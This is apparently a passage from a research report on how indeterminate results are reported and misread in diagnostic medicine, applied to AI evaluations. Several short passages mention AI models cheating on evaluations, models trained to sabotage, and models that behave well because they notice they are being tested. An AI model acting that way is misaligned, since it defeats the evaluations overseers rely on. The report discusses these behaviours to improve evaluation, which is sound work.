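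- how many people reached each stage of the study, in a flow diagram;
- how the new test's results compare with those of the reference standard, in a table.

STARD's term "indeterminate" is broader than Simel's and covers any result that is neither positive nor negative. The guide to the checklist, *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016), encourages researchers always to report how often such results occurred and why. For some tests, as many as 40% of results have been indeterminate, which limits a test's usefulness no matter how accurate its other results are.

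Researchers also have to report their cut-offs and state whether they chose them before seeing the data. When a test has three possible results, someone who sets the inconclusive range afterwards can set it to include the cases the test got wrong.

The checklist leaves the choice of method open. Cohen and colleagues describe several, including a worst case that counts every unclear result as an error and a best case that counts every one as correct. For the 1,000 people in the table, the best case would give a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Stahlmann and colleagues criticise STARD for listing simple methods without making a clear recommendation or indicating that some studies need better ones.

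*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the STARD checklist to tests that rely on AI, such as software that looks for lesions in dental X-rays. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026), STARD-AI keeps the core principles of STARD and adds items on data sources, data labelling and preparation, system development, external testing, fairness and transparency.

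The items on data matter for unclear results because researchers may discard blurred images while preparing a dataset. The AI system then never produces a result for those images, so nobody can count them in a 3-by-2 table. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (2026), a review of AI reporting checklists, warns that STARD-AI's added length may discourage people from using it.

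Unclear cases can also be left out before a study begins. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study in which emergency clinicians used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. The researchers enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Other studies that did not enroll patients this way reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of at least 92%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that those studies may have excluded difficult patients or ambiguous scans, although the teams may also have differed in skill.

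Pavlou and colleagues are concerned that developers often test new medical AI systems first on clearly ill patients and healthy people, which forces a binary distinction. In a real clinic, many people have another condition that resembles the disease.

### How often researchers comply

Stahlmann and colleagues cite two surveys in which only about a third of studies reported unclear results adequately. The larger survey, by Shinkins and colleagues, combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies, of which 400 (35%) had adequate reporting. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because the reviewers disagreed about what counted as adequate.

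The smaller survey, *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* (Prager, Bowdridge and colleagues, 2020), covered 74 studies of bedside ultrasound in acute care. On average, the studies included about 20 of the 30 STARD items, so researchers seem to neglect unclear results more than most other items. The STARD checklist has helped a little, as Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies included an average of 1.4 more items after the 2003 version appeared.

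Better reporting alone would not improve the analysis. Stahlmann and colleagues reviewed 110 articles on statistical methods for missing and unclear results. Some methods use what is known about a patient to fill in several plausible values for a missing result, and others model the test's accuracy and the missing results together. Researchers have rarely used these methods on the tests they are evaluating. In one survey of heart-scan studies, 40% of the studies excluded the unclear results.

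One reason may be that the methods are hard to find and apply. Few of the articles came with computer code or other software, and Stahlmann and colleagues found many of them only by following citations, because their database search had missed them. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test* (2026) notes in its introduction that researchers still often analyse only the people with complete data. That does little harm if very few results are missing, but readers can't tell unless the researchers report how many are.

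### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI evaluators can adopt the reporting rules almost unchanged. Suppose the company schedules 1,000 deletion tests for version B of its coding agent, but only 900 produce a usable record. B asks for confirmation in 810 of those 900. That is 90% of the usable tests, the same as version A's rate, but 81% of the scheduled ones. If B also asked in all 100 missing tests, its rate across the 1,000 scheduled tests would be 91%.

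With the company's five-point margin, the lowest acceptable rate is 85%, so the missing tests could change the verdict. Readers can work this out if the evaluator gives both denominators, 900 and 1,000, instead of reporting only "90%". METR did something similar when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the model's cheating.

The evaluator should also report why the 100 tests are missing. If the company's server crashed, the evaluator can run them again. If B got stuck in a loop whenever a folder contained thousands of files, the missing tests are evidence about B, and grouping them with the server crashes would be misleading. Banister, Ramsay and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulties with defining diagnostic accuracy study outcomes*, separated causes this way when they compared four imaging methods for the eye disease glaucoma in 943 people. Between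 4% and 8% of the results were indeterminate, and they sorted these into poor-quality images, distorted images, cases the software didn't classify, and patients who couldn't take the test.

A report that covers every scheduled test still omits cases the evaluator never scheduled. If a benchmark's designers remove every prompt their human labellers disagree on, a model may score well because only clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests remain. The designers can at least publish how many prompts they removed.

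The accuracy calculations are harder to apply to AI evaluations because they require a reference standard. Doctors can eventually find out which people with inconclusive scans had bladder cancer. Evaluators have no equivalent way to confirm whether a model would sabotage its developer, so they can't fill in the two columns of a 3-by-2 table. The inconclusive result in the worked example halved the odds of disease, but nobody can calculate whether Apollo's inability to assess Claude Opus 4.6 should have raised or lowered the odds that the model was misaligned.

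Evaluators can create a reference standard for some questions. A company can manually review the updates that its drift checker has assessed, and researchers can plant faults in a system or train models to misbehave. Evaluators could then count how often a tool gives no verdict, separately for faulty and sound systems. But the sabotage-trained models in the test of Anthropic's audit had not learned to hide what they were doing, so they are somewhat like the severely ill patients in early studies of medical AI. A tool that identifies them may do worse on subtler cases.

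Medical reference standards can also be missing or imperfect, and 67 of the articles that Stahlmann and colleagues reviewed deal with this problem. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study in which chest scans for COVID-19 had a specificity of only 25%, but the reference standard was a single laboratory test that can miss early infections. Some of the apparent false positives may therefore have been real infections.

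When no good reference standard exists, statisticians can use *latent class models* to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from the pattern of agreement among them. These models generally need at least three tests, and they can overestimate accuracy if the tests tend to make the same mistakes and the model doesn't allow for it. This would be a serious problem for evaluating AI systems that recognise when someone is testing them. A system that behaves well in one test because it has noticed the test will probably do so in the others, and the agreement between the tests would make them all look more accurate than they are.

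## How do clinicians and patients misread indeterminate results?

Even when researchers count unclear results properly, doctors and patients can misread them. Some treat an unclear result as negative, some as positive, and some as a reason to keep testing. There is evidence for each mistake, although later work has weakened some of the best-known findings.

### Lung scans read as negative

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lungs. It can kill within days, but the anticoagulant drugs used to treat it can cause serious bleeding, so missing a clot and treating a patient who doesn't have one are both dangerous. For many years the usual first test was a ventilation-perfusion scan, which shows where air and blood reach in the lungs. Specialists typically reported the result as normal, or as a low, intermediate or high probability of embolism.

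The PIOPED study, published as *Value of the ventilation/perfusion scan in acute pulmonary embolism* (1990), measured how often patients in each scan category had an embolism. The researchers scanned 931 patients, and 755 of them had an angiogram, an X-ray of the lung arteries that served as the reference standard. The embolism rate was 88% after a high-probability scan, 33% after an intermediate one and about 12% after a low-probability one. Since 33% of all the patients with an angiogram had an embolism, an intermediate scan left the odds almost unchanged (a likelihood ratio of 0.97), which makes it closer to strictly indeterminate than most real results.

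A "low probability" scan therefore meant, on average, about a one-in-eight chance of a potentially fatal clot. The doctors in the study had also recorded how strongly they suspected an embolism before the scan. *Combining clinical probability and ventilation-perfusion scan for diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Hogg, 2000) lists most of the results for clinical suspicion and scan combined. The 40% figure below comes from a weaker source, a textbook passage reposted on the website Wenxuecity.

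| Scan result | Suspicion before the scan | Patients with an embolism |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | High | 28 of 29 (97%) |
| High probability | Moderate | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| Low probability | High | 40% |
| Low probability | Low | 4 of 90 (4%) |
| Normal | Any | 5 of 128 (4%) |

A low-probability scan was about as reassuring as a normal one when the doctor had thought an embolism unlikely, but it left a 40% risk when the doctor had strongly suspected one. A single likelihood ratio could explain both results. If the scan cuts the odds of an embolism to a third of their previous value, a patient who starts with a 10% risk ends with about 4%, and a patient who starts with 67% ends with 40%. Readers can easily skip this calculation when the report already contains the words "low probability".

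*Diagnostic Value of Ventilation-Perfusion Lung Scanning in Patients with Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, a 1985 study of 305 patients with abnormal scans, found that between 25% and 40% of those with a low-probability pattern had an embolism. The study concluded that the common practice of ruling out an embolism on the basis of such a scan was incorrect.

*Clinicians' interpretation of the indeterminate ventilation-perfusion scan report* (Kember, Euinton and Morcos, 1997) provides the most direct evidence of misreading. Over nine months, the researchers' hospital reported 131 of 413 consecutive scans as indeterminate, and they read the case notes of 111 of those patients. Doctors had misrecorded the result in 39 cases, 37 times as negative and twice as positive. None of the 37 patients received anticoagulants. Kember and colleagues estimated that 30–40% of patients with indeterminate scans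 may have an embolism, so perhaps 11 to 15 of the 37 went without treatment they needed. Every clinical team made the mistake, even though the reports used "indeterminate", a more neutral term than "low probability".

In *Lung scan reports* (Gray, McKillop and Bessent, 1993), 65% of the 194 consultant physicians in Scotland who answered a survey took a low-probability scan to mean that the diagnosis was uncertain, which was about right. They did worse with a clear result, and only 34% understood that a normal scan made an embolism highly unlikely. In a later survey, *Clinicians' interpretation of ventilation/perfusion (V/Q) lung scan reports*, most clinicians understood the probability labels, and most would order a CT scan after an inconclusive result, while 16% would instead rely on their clinical judgement and treat the patient as having an embolism.

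Doctors may well read more carefully when they fill in a questionnaire than when they work on a busy ward. In *Referral Patterns and Diagnostic Yield of Lung Scintigraphy*, a study of 1,008 lung scans, only 21.5% of patients with an intermediate result had a CT scan of the lung arteries within two weeks. Doctors didn't necessarily misread the other results, because they could have treated the patient at once or looked for clots in the legs, and some patients have a lung scan because they can't safely have CT. The case notes are stronger evidence because doctors recorded the wrong result in them, but the notes come from a single hospital in the 1990s.

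### Gene variants read as positive

Genetic tests for inherited cancer risk sometimes find a change that the laboratory can't classify as harmful or harmless, which it reports as a *variant of uncertain significance*. Harmful variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 raise the risk of breast cancer, and many women with breast cancer who carry one have both breasts removed. Under US guidelines, doctors should not base treatment on an uncertain variant. Most uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassify turn out to be harmless. *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results* (Nunez, Govind and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 89% of reclassified variants moved towards harmless and 11% towards harmful.

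In *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making*, Kurian, Li and colleagues (2017) surveyed 377 surgeons and women with early breast cancer in Georgia and Los Angeles, 666 of whom reported a genetic test. Half of the surgeons with the fewest breast cancer patients, and a quarter of those with the most, said they managed patients with an uncertain BRCA variant the same way as patients with a harmful one. About half of the average-risk patients with an uncertain variant had both breasts removed, which Kurian and colleagues took as a sign that patients and some surgeons had a limited understanding of the result.

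Many women choose the operation after a negative result too. In the same survey, 42% of average-risk women with no variant had it, compared with 51% of those with an uncertain variant. Only about 60 women in the survey had an uncertain variant, so the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. The women also reported their own test results, and some may have remembered them wrongly.

*Uptake, Results, and Outcomes of Germline Multiple-Gene Sequencing* (Kurian, Ward and colleagues, 2018) used test results obtained directly from the laboratories. The study covered the same two regions, and probably many of the same women, but the gap disappeared. The table shows the share of women who had both breasts removed or, in the 2018 study, a preventive mastectomy.

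| Study | Harmful variant | Uncertain variant | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurian and colleagues, 2017, higher prior risk | 80% | 43% | 34% |
| Kurian and colleagues, 2017, average prior risk | 85% | 51% | 42% |
| Kurian and colleagues, 2018 | 79% (BRCA1 or BRCA2) | 30% | 35% |
| Nunez and colleagues, 2026 | Excluded | 25% | 15% |

In the 2018 study, about 14% of patients with an uncertain result said their surgeon had strongly recommended a preventive mastectomy, the same share as among patients with a negative result, compared with 51% of those with a harmful BRCA variant. This is hard to reconcile with what the surgeons said about themselves. The surgeons who gave the worst answers may see few patients, or some surgeons may have taken "the same way" to mean closer monitoring or a referral rather than surgery.

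The largest study supports the 2018 result. *Utilization of Cancer Screening, Prevention, and Treatment in Women* (2025), by Nielsen, Russell and colleagues, including Kurian, used insurance claims for 50,657 women tested by one commercial laboratory. Among the 22,699 with breast cancer, those with uncertain variants had no more surgery, other treatment or monitoring than those with negative results. Among the women without cancer, those with uncertain variants were slightly more likely to have mammograms. Averages over so many women could still hide a minority of surgeons who misread the result, but a common mistake with large effects is unlikely.

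Nunez and colleagues found the opposite at one centre in South Florida. They studied 326 women who could have had a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and some tissue around it. After adjustment for age, stage and other factors, women with an uncertain variant had 2.2 times the odds of having a double mastectomy instead of a lumpectomy, compared with women with a negative result. The 95% interval is 1.1 to 4.4, so the effect could be small. The researchers don't know what the women had been told about their results, or whether all of them had the results before deciding on surgery. They describe the finding as a hypothesis for others to test.

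The study's abstract also misstates the double mastectomy rates as 39.7% with an uncertain variant and 24.8% with a negative result. In the paper's table, these figures are the percentages of women with uncertain variants among those who had a double mastectomy (39.7%) and those who had a lumpectomy (24.8%). The actual rates were 25% (23 of 91) with an uncertain variant and 15% (35 of 235) with a negative result.

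Even if the Florida result is right, women there responded to uncertain results very differently from how women elsewhere responded to harmful ones. *Use of breast surveillance between women with pathogenic variants* followed 889 women and found that those with uncertain variants had risk-reducing mastectomies at about a sixth of the rate of those with harmful ones. Local habits probably matter too. In *Rates of Variants of Uncertain Significance Among Patients With Breast Cancer*, none of the 103 patients with uncertain variants and non-metastatic cancer had a preventive double mastectomy.

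### Prostate tests and the next test

Doctors can screen men for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood. The test is unreliable because an enlarged prostate can raise the PSA level without cancer, and the level can be low even when cancer is present (American College of Physicians [ACP], 2013). The next step is often a biopsy, in which a doctor uses a needle to remove samples of the prostate. The biopsy has its own risks.

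Sah, Elias and Ariely (2013), in *Investigation momentum*, asked whether an inconclusive PSA result makmen more willing to have a biopsy than no test at all. The participants were men who might face the choice as patients, not clinicians. According to Nature World News (2013), which describes four groups, 40% of those given an inconclusive result said they would probably have a biopsy, compared with 25% of those given no test. After an elevated result, 62% chose one. An inconclusive result therefore increased willingness to have a biopsy about two-fifths as much as an elevated result did.

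Sah later explained, in Health Imaging's *What can radiology do to curb investigation momentum?*, that the inconclusive result gave no information about the likelihood of cancer. The two groups had equally good reason to want a biopsy, so the extra 15 points are hard to defend as caution. The men may have been following a sensible habit, because in ordinary life an unclear result often means that something looked slightly wrong, and a doctor who orders a test presumably has a reason. They were also stating intentions, and fewer might have gone through with a real biopsy.

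It is unclear whether doctors behave this way. *The beguiling pursuit of more information* (2001) found that practising urologists and academic physicians gave information more weight if they had to pursue it than if they had it from the start. That could encourage a chain of tests, but it isn't the same as ordering a biopsy because the last test failed. Kember and colleagues' hospital did too little follow-up, as only 12 of the 111 patients had further tests. A man in a survey can ask for a biopsy without consequence, while a doctor has to arrange an unpleasant procedure for a sick patient.

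### When caution is not a misreading

Acting on an unclear result can be right if missing the disease would do serious harm. Suppose a doctor considers an untreated embolism ten times as harmful as unnecessary treatment. If no further test is available, treatment makes sense when the probability of an embolism is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In PIOPED, the average patient with a low-probability scan had a 12% risk, which is high enough to justify treatment, but the risk was 4%, too low to justify it, for those who had seemed unlikely to have an embolism before the scan.

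This is why behaviour alone seldom shows that someone misread a result. Doctors in Kember and colleagues' hospital managed 52 patients on clinical grounds without further tests and gave anticoagulants to 20 of them. With a risk of 30–40%, those 20 decisions may have been sound, and so may some of the decisions not to treat, if the patient was likely to bleed. But the notes of 37 patients called the scan negative, which shows that their doctors misread it and were weighing the wrong risk.

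A missed clot is also more dangerous for some patients than for others with the same result. *The low-probability lung scan*, published in 1995, followed 77 patients who had low-probability scans and hearts or lungs already in poor condition. Six of them (7.8%) died of an embolism within days. Among 711 patients who also had nondiagnostic scans but had healthier hearts and lungs, one did (0.14%). The paper called the term "low probability" misleading for the first group and proposed abandoning it for them. A clot that a healthy person survives may kill someone with a failing heart, so the deaths don't show that the scans were less accurate in the first group. Either way, a doctor who took "low probability" to mean "low risk" would have been wrong about those patients.

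A double mastectomy is harder to justify as a precaution, since it offers most women no survival benefit and can't be undone if the laboratory later decides the variant is harmless. Women may have other reasons for the operation, such as fear of a second cancer, and those reasons also apply after a negative result.

### Changing the report

In March 2009, one hospital in New York dropped its probability labels and replaced five categories with three: embolism present, embolism absent and nondiagnostic. "Embolism absent" combined the old normal, very low and low categories. In *Successful and Safe Implementation of a Trinary Interpretation and Reporting Strategy*, Glaser, Chamarthy and colleagues compared the six months before the change with the six months after, counting patients who developed a clot in the lungs or legs within three months of a negative result.

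| | Five categories | Three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 778 | 664 |
| High probability, or embolism present | 38 (4.9%) | 56 (8.4%) |
| Intermediate, or nondiagnostic | 39 (5.0%) | 23 (3.5%) |
| Low, very low or normal, or embolism absent | 701 (90.1%) | 585 (88.1%) |
| Later clots among negatives | 8 (1.1%) | 9 (1.5%) |

Glaser and colleagues concluded that the change in wording was safe because the difference in missed clots was not significant. That doesn't show that the two rates match, just as it wouldn't for two versions of an AI agent. A 90% interval for the rise runs from about −0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, so the rate could have more than doubled, and the researchers had not decided beforehand how large a rise would be acceptable. When they changed the wording, they also began to count some previously unclear scans as positive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect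 of the wording.

The researchers had the impression that the new reports communicated more clearly, but they didn't measure whether doctors understood them better and suggested a formal survey. The simpler scheme was possible partly because the hospital's patients had a low risk. Doctors later found a clot in only 1.5% of the 463 patients with a low-probability scan, so treating these scans as negative was reasonable there. In PIOPED, where most patients also had an angiogram, the rate was 12%. Reporting an embolism as "absent" at that rate would have made it official policy to misread low-probability scans as negative, as many doctors already did.

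The label "low-probability" is hard to replace with a percentage, because the share of patients with such a scan who had clots has ranged from 1.5% to 40%, depending on the patients and on how researchers looked for clots. A report could instead give the scan's likelihood ratio, which the doctor would combine with their own estimate of how likely a clot was before the scan. None of these studies tested whether doctors would use the ratio correctly.

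The evidence is better for following an unclear result with a particular test. Hogg describes a study of patients who had a nondiagnostic lung scan and whose doctors thought an embolism unlikely. Eight of 175 turned out to have a clot. Repeated ultrasound scans of every patient's legs lowered the rate of missed clots from 4.4% to 1.7%. This shows that the extra test is useful, but not that a line in the report would make doctors order it.

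Breast radiologists use categories that specify the next step. In BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system for breast imaging, category 3 means "probably benign" and calls for another scan after a short interval. Radiology Business' *LDCT Lung-cancer Screening* reported that the college was using the same structure for its lung cancer screening system, which was then still under development. *LungRADS v1 Summary* describes the finished system, in which category 3 calls for a low-dose CT scan after six months.

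That system also has a category 0, "incomplete", for cases in which the radiologist needs more images or an earlier scan for comparison, whereas category 3 describes how likely cancer is. A doctor who receives either one knows what to do next without interpreting an adjective. This should prevent the mistakes in Kember and colleagues' case notes, but the summary gives instructions without testing whether doctors follow them.

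### What this predicts for "unverifiable"

Applying these findings to AI evaluations is inference, because none of these doctors and patients was reading one. Suppose an evaluator reports that it can't verify whether version B of the coding agent asks before deleting files, because the logs omit B's questions. The lung-scan evidence suggests that some readers will treat this as a match. This mistake is most likely when someone summarizes the verdict in a shorter document, as the hospital doctors did, and changes "unverifiable" to "no problems found".

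Whether readers mistake an indeterminate result for a pass or a fail probably depends on what they would have done without it. A patient gets no anticoagulants unless a doctor prescribes them, so reading an unclear scan as negative required no action. Similarly, a company that has already planned B's release can read an indeterminate verdict as a pass without changing its plans. A cautious customer who hasn't yet bought the agent might read the same verdict as a fail.

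The prostate experiment suggests that others will ask for more tests, perhaps more than they would have wanted without any test of B. They could easily order another thousand deletion tests that use the same defective logs. Naming the missing record in the verdict would make that less likely, if category 0 is a good guide.

The genetic studies are more encouraging, since most patients seem to treat an uncertain variant much like a negative result, as the guidelines recommend. But that advice is sound because most of the uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassify turn out to be harmless. Nobody has comparable figures for AI systems with unverifiable verdicts, so readers who treated those verdicts as if no problem had been found might be wrong far more often.

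The weakest part of the analogy is that most of these medical tests worked, so their results were closer to "inconclusive" than "unverifiable". People may react differently when the evidence is missing altogether, especially if they suspect the developer could have supplied it.

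## Do people decide better with graded outputs than with binary ones?

In several laboratory experiments, psychologists found that people made fewer mistakes with an alarm that had three or four levels than with one that was either on or off. But when some of the same researchers tried an on-off alarm with a stricter threshold, it did at least as well as the graded ones, so the advantage of graded alarms is less certain than it first appeared.

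### Trusting an alarm too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. For example, a reviewer might see "match" from a drift checker and approve the update without opening the logs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such behaviour, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. It also warns against judging people only by their results. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate tool will usually be right but won't catch any of its mistakes.

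The opposite problem is the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people who have had many false alarms respond slowly or stop responding. Designers often cause it by making a detector very sensitive so that it misses nothing. If real faults are rare, most of its alarms will be false, even if the detector is good.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 people, using alarms that were correct between 10% and 90% of the time. When half or fewer of the alarms were correct and people couldn't check them, most participants ignored a substantial number. Some ignored nearly all of them, while others responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were correct, a strategy called *probability matching*.

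Matching your response rate to the alarms' accuracy wastes information, even though it feels reasonable. If 70% of alarms are correct and you can't tell which, responding to all of them is right 70% of the time, while responding to a random 70% is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

In the second experiment, people could check an alarm against the underlying data, and they ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. A heavier workload did make a difference, however. Giving people access to the evidence may therefore matter more than the alarm's wording.

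Researchers distinguish *compliance*, which is acting on an alarm, from *reliance*, which is taking the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. A company complies with its drift checker when it stops an update after an alarm, and relies on it when it releases an update without inspecting it because no alarm went off. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are correct, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when there is no alarm.

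Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) found in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that people's trust in one of a tool's signals depends on how accurate its other signal is. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits and had two seconds to decide whether each grid contained a 3. Before each grid, a red or green light showed a tool's prediction. In two groups of students, the green light was right 90% of the time for both, but the red light was right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. The group with the more accurate red light trusted the green light, but the green light had no measurable influence on the other group.

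When the researchers varied the accuracy of the green light instead, students' responses to the red light changed little. The journal version, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), reports the same asymmetry in response times, but not in the confidence students reported.

If this carries over to AI evaluation, a tool that reports too many false mismatches will also make people trust its matches less. The students' main mistake was relying on the lights too little, since all four groups would have done better by always obeying them.

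### What three and four levels changed

Graded alarms are meant to counter the cry-wolf effect. A *likelihood alarm* keeps the sensitive threshold but divides its alerts into levels, so that people can focus on the alerts most likely to be real.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals by subtracting three-digit numbers under time pressure. Meanwhile, an automatic system checked containers of the finished product. When it raised an alert, the students had five seconds to decide, from the alert alone, whether to repair the container. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for each unnecessary repair or missed fault.

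All three versions of the system distinguished faulty containers from sound ones equally well. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each version raised 68 alerts. The binary version showed a red light for every alert. The three-level version had red and yellow, and the four-level version had red, amber and yellow, with messages such as "probably too high". The students practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then learned how often each colour was correct.

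| System | Alert | Share correct | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The students with graded alarms answered no more alerts than the others, but they were better at choosing which ones to answer. They made fewer wrong decisions with three alarm levels than with binary alarms, and fewer still with four. Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults, which are the more dangerous error in a real plant, did not differ significantly between the systems, and neither did performance on the ordering task.

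The table allows a rough check on this. Since the students saw only a colour, they must have chosen almost at random among alerts of the same colour. On that assumption, they made about 22 unnecessary repairs with the binary system, 10 with three levels and 9 with four. They ignored about 13 real faults with the binary system, 12 with three levels and 9 with four. With around 15 students per group, a fall from 13 to 9 could easily fail to be statistically significant, so the result for missed faults is better described as inconclusive than as no effect.

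An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, with the same accuracy for each colour, had similar results. People answered about 70% of binary alarms. With three levels, they answered 99% of red alerts but only 31% of yellow ones, which came to 47% of alerts overall. People therefore ignored more alerts when they were graded, but most of the ones they ignored probably didn't matter.

Wiczorek and colleagues offered another possible explanation for their four-level result. The students responded to most of the amber alerts but almost none of the yellow ones, as if yellow meant the same as green, so they may have reduced the four levels to two. In that case, the benefit came from a stricter threshold for action, and a binary alarm with that threshold would have worked just as well.

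Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding a strict binary alarm to the comparison. It went off only for containers that the four-level system would have marked red or amber, and 69% of its alarms were correct. But it missed about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, while the sensitive alarm missed about one.

People using the strict alarm nevertheless missed the fewest faults, even counting those the alarm never signalled, because they responded to practically every alarm. They were also the best at telling faulty containers from sound ones. People with the four-level system did significantly better at this than people with the sensitive binary alarm, but people with the three-level system did not. Ten of the 14 people with four levels ignored most of the lowest warnings, and half treated the middle level almost exactly like the top one, so the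 worry that people would collapse the levels was largely right.

This is strong evidence against grading for its own sake, but the experiment favored the strict alarm. Participants lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for an unnecessary repair, so one threshold was about right for everyone, and the strict alarm was close to it. If a missed fault had lost them ten times as many points as an unnecessary repair, it would have made sense to respond even to the yellow alerts that were correct 18% of the time, which the strict alarm would have hidden. An outside evaluator's readers differ in how much harm each kind of error would do them, which also limits the cost rule for abstaining. A graded output lets each reader choose a threshold.

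Zirk and colleagues also doubted that designers would build an alarm that misses more faults, because the designers might have to answer for those misses. The researchers considered four levels a reasonable compromise. Companies that sell oversight tools may well feel the same pressure to avoid misses.

### Experiments in which grading did not help

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found no benefit from adding a third level to a binary alert. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. The binary alert either signalled a conflict or did not. The three-level alert added a "maybe" for aircraft that would pass near the edge of the protected zone.

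The third level did not make pilots faster or more accurate overall in either of two experiments, each with 12 pilots. In the first, their steering error was about 7% larger with three levels. In the second, three levels made them less accurate at spotting conflicts when the steering was difficult.

Twelve pilots are too few to rule out a modest benefit. But the binary alert in these experiments was correct more than 70% of the time, compared with 43% in the chemical plant, so there were relatively few false alarms for a third level to address. The pilots could also look at the traffic themselves, so the middle level mostly repeated what they could already see, that a case was close.

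People seem to respond to how often an alarm is right, which the terms "sensitive" and "strict" don't describe. The pilots detected conflicts much better in the second experiment, when the alert was more sensitive and gave more false alarms, and Wickens and Colcombe recommended a sensitive setting. Zirk's students did best with a strict one. But despite their different thresholds, the pilots' alert was right about 70% of the time and the students' alarm 69%, because conflicts were more common in the flight simulation than faults were in the plant simulation. Wickens and Colcombe also warned against extending their advice to alerts that are usually wrong.

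*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment in which grading did harm. Students searched X-ray images of subway passengers' bags for weapons and other forbidden items. A simulated AI system labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe" in the binary version, and the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe". Separate groups used systems that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

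With the two less accurate systems, the labels made no significant difference. At 90% accuracy, the binary version was clearly better. Zhou measured performance with d′, a score for how well someone tells targets from harmless images. The system alone scored 2.56, students with binary labels scored about 11% higher, and students with graded labels scored 1.87.

Only 18 datasets were usable, six at each level of accuracy. Zhou recruited 21 students and explains why one was excluded, but doesn't account for the other two missing datasets. With six people in each group, one or two who misunderstood the task could produce a result like this.

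The intermediate labels also don't easily explain the size of the drop. At 90% accuracy, only 16 of every 100 images carried "Warning" or "Possible safe". A student who followed the two clear labels and tossed a coin for those 16 would have scored about 2.4. So the students must also have misjudged some of the clearly labelled images. Perhaps the intermediate labels made them doubt all the system's labels, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

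"Possible safe" is a hedged pass. With the least accurate system, 20% of the images with that label contained a forbidden item, compared with 9% of those labelled "Safe". The binary version labelled both groups "Safe". Students who used this system tended to rate the graded labels as more competent and reliable, though the difference was not significant, and they said in interviews that they wanted more information even if it slowed them down. Users may prefer graded labels without making better decisions.

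### Showing how confident the tool is

A tool can display a number or highlight the doubtful parts of its answer instead of naming levels. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reviewed experiments of this kind. People calibrated their trust better in some, but in others, such as one that drew rings around sonar signals to show how likely a target was, they were no better at telling targets from noise.

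Du and colleagues suspected that it mattered which probability people saw. They had 60 students keep a swarm of simulated drones on course while using an imperfect detector to search the drones' photos for people. Students who learned how often the detector's alarms and silences were correct, or how often it was right overall, used it more appropriately and scored higher than students who learned its hit rate (sensitivity).

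People have to combine a hit rate with how common threats are to judge how far to trust an alarm, and most find this hard. An evaluator who publishes only a drift checker's hit rate may therefore lead readers to overestimate how many of its alarms are correct.

Results for language models are also mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores made people's trust match the tool's reliability without improving their decisions. People still couldn't tell which answers were right among those with similar confidence scores.

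This limit is probably quite general. Suppose a tool answers two yes-or-no questions, one with 70% confidence and the other with 90%, and you know nothing about either question. The sensible choice is to follow both answers, so the confidence figures don't change your decision. They help only if you have another option for the doubtful answer, such as checking it, relying on your own knowledge or declining to act.

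Highlighting uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared displays that marked uncertainty in tokens (words or pieces of words), in relations within the answer, or in the whole answer. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. Marking relations made people follow fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked.

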